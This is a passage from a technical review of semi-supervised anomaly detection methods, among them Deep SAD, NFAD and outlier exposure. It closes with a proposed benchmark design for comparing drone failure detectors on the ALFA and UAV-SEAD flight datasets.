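plus a penalty on large network weights. The number η sets the importance of the known failures. A failure with d² = 0.1 adds 10η to the sum, while one with d² = 10 adds only 0.1η, so training moves failures outwards.

*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) explains that the trained detector uses d² as its anomaly score and needs no further labels. A new type of failure may also land far from the centre, because training gathered only normal readings there, but this is not guaranteed.

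*Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) attributes Deep SAD's strength mainly to its first training stage, in which the network learns as part of an autoencoder. In Wheat and colleagues' simulation, Deep SAD improved steadily with more faults but still performed worse than the simple nearest-neighbour method.

NFAD, from *Normalizing flows for deep anomaly detection* (2019), uses a flow to make artificial anomalies. The flow learns the distribution of normal data. The program then draws numbers from the tails of the base distribution and runs the flow backwards to turn them into improbable readings. With the earlier function z = (x − 10)/2, values of z above 3 or below −3 become readings above 16 or below 4. An ordinary classifier then learns to separate normal readings from these artificial anomalies and any available real failures. NFAD's developers report results comparable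 to or better than those of competing methods across different numbers of known anomalies.

The artificial anomalies cover many ways a failure might differ from normal operation, so the classifier depends less on the known failure types. But they all come from the low-density tails of the flow. Readings from a stuck sensor can have unusually high density, and NFAD would then produce no artificial examples like them. Adding a real recording of a stuck sensor to the training data could fill that gap.

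Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, takes its extra examples from a different dataset. For a density model, training adds a penalty unless the log-likelihood of normal examples exceeds that of the outliers by a chosen margin. In their image experiments, this reduced the tendency of models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs to give house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs. The outliers don't have to match the test anomalies, but the model has to learn a useful difference from them. For a drone, training with flights by other aircraft as outliers might only teach the model to recognise the aircraft.

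### What a fair comparison would need

*Spectrum Anomaly Detection in OFDMA Systems* (2026), a study of radio jamming, has a good design for this comparison. It compares a detector trained only on normal signals with classifiers trained on either all types of jammer or all but one. Testing them on the omitted type shows how well a classifier performs on a jammer missing from its training data. The classifier trained on all types gives an upper limit for comparison.

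A drone version could compare CalNF, AeroTSBoost, a flow trained on normal flights, and a simple rule based on the gap between commanded and measured angles. Every detector would need to use the same channels and the same length of recording for each score. Researchers could then train the detectors that use failures on one, five and 20 failed flights, and test them separately on new flights with the same type of failure and on flights with a type left out of training.

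Researchers should also use the same failures to choose every detector's settings, because how the settings are chosen can affect the ranking, as Škvára and colleagues found. If a detector is trained on one failed flight but tuned on ten more, the experiment no longer tests learning from one failure. Researchers could set the thresholds on separate normal flights and compare the detectors at the same number of false alarms per hour.

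ALFA is large enough for only part of this test. Researchers could train on its 14 control-surface faults and test on its 23 engine failures, or the reverse, but its two elevator failures are too few for reliable results. UAV-SEAD would allow four larger tests, since each of its families has at least 41 flights. But its labels don't mark exactly when an anomaly begins, so researchers would still need ALFA to measure how quickly each detector reacts.
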